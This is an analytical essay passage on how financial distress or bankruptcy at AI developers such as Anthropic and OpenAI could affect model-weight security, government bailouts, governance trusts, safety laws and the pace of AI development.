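If an AI developer failed financially, its model weights would be less likely to go to a careless buyer than one might expect. An American company that reorganises in bankruptcy can reject contracts it no longer wants, leaving its suppliers with a claim for damages. Anthropic earns a high margin on serving customers, so if it could drop its fixed payments, the business would probably be worth more operating than sold off in parts. The most likely buyers would be large technology companies with safety staff, and the US government can block a foreign buyer on national security grounds.

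Theft of model weights may be the bigger danger. Protecting weights takes skilled people and slows research, and Anthropic delayed its next model partly to improve that protection. A developer in financial distress might lose those people months before any court became involved, and its old weights would still be worth stealing.

### Government rescue

No government has rescued a leading AI developer. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the US government might backstop the financing of AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because other developers would replace any that failed.

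The pressure for a rescue would be stronger now. OpenAI's failure would hurt Oracle, SoftBank and the lenders to its data centres at the same time. Once Nvidia's Ohio guarantee takes effect, such a failure would also leave Nvidia owing money. Managers and lenders who expected a rescue would have less reason to avoid risk.

A government rescue could bring strict safety conditions, but also pressure to go faster. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Anthropic has refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and refusing would be harder if the company needed government money.

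### Which protections would survive

Anthropic has unusually strong protection against its shareholders. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its board. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors who wanted to sell Mythos to everyone could not simply vote the board out. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

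As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that this status could lead some investors to value the shares less, which would make raising money more expensive. Anthropic nevertheless sold its shares above the planned price range.

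These protections would probably survive financial distress at Anthropic but not bankruptcy. The trust and the founders exercise their power through special classes of shares. When creditors take over a bankrupt company, the court usually approves a plan that cancels the old shares, and the new owners decide what replaces them. They could keep the trust if they thought it helped the business. Courts have rarely had to decide how the duties of a public benefit corporation apply once it is insolvent.

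The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and its safety committee can stop a model's release. The foundation held about 26% of the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, so its wealth depends on OpenAI's value. If OpenAI were short of money, stopping a release could cost the foundation much of what it has to give away, and a bankruptcy could eliminate both its shares and its control.

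Laws are more durable, because regulators can still enforce safety rules against a bankrupt company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company will meet its duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, those it uses only internally. But these laws mainly require developers to assess risks and report on them. They do not require a developer to show that it can pay for its safety work, whereas a new American airline must show that it can cover its costs.

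Amodei's proposals would go further, since they would let government or licensed testers block both a release and internal training. Safety advocates liked an earlier draft bill from Anthropic less. They said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Could a crash make AI safer?

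Some people who worry about AI might welcome a crash. Noah Giansiracusa, a critic of Anthropic's warnings, told Scientific American that there was "Zero chance there will be a slowdown" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*). Pauses later in 2026 showed this was too strong, but they lasted only weeks. Training the largest models needs new money every year, so a collapse in funding could slow the race for years, as one did in American telecom, where spending fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002.

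The slowdown would be uneven. Everyone else, including developers with weaker safeguards, could cheaply buy the chips that the leading developers could no longer afford, until those chips went out of date. Developers with government money or a profitable parent company would keep going.

Richer companies might also take over the work. Google already pays for its AI research with profits from its other businesses, and Rose found a clear link between low profits and accidents only at smaller airlines. But no legal trust would bind the new owner, and buyers often cut research that doesn't suit them. Bell Labs stopped doing fundamental research within three years of Lucent's merger with Alcatel.

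Safety could also pay for itself, and then even a poor developer would want to keep it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies then copied those practices. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay to its next model, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not panic. But a good reputation takes years to pay off, and a company in distress needs cash within months.

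Some people also suspect that calls for a slowdown are really about money. Blackman (2026), in *AI slow-down?*, asks whether the warnings are about safety or about slowing competition, since they came as doubts about the economics of AI were growing. Scientific American notes that Anthropic called for a pause days after it filed confidentially to sell shares. Critics also accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its lead, according to *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026).

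A slowdown would suit a developer that was struggling to pay for ever larger training runs, because its rivals would have to stop spending too. It would suit Anthropic and OpenAI much less, because both need fast growth to pay for the compute they have ordered. If better models arrived more slowly, their revenue would probably grow more slowly, but the payments would still fall due. This makes their calls for a slowdown more believable, but it also gives them a reason to abandon those calls if their sales disappoint.
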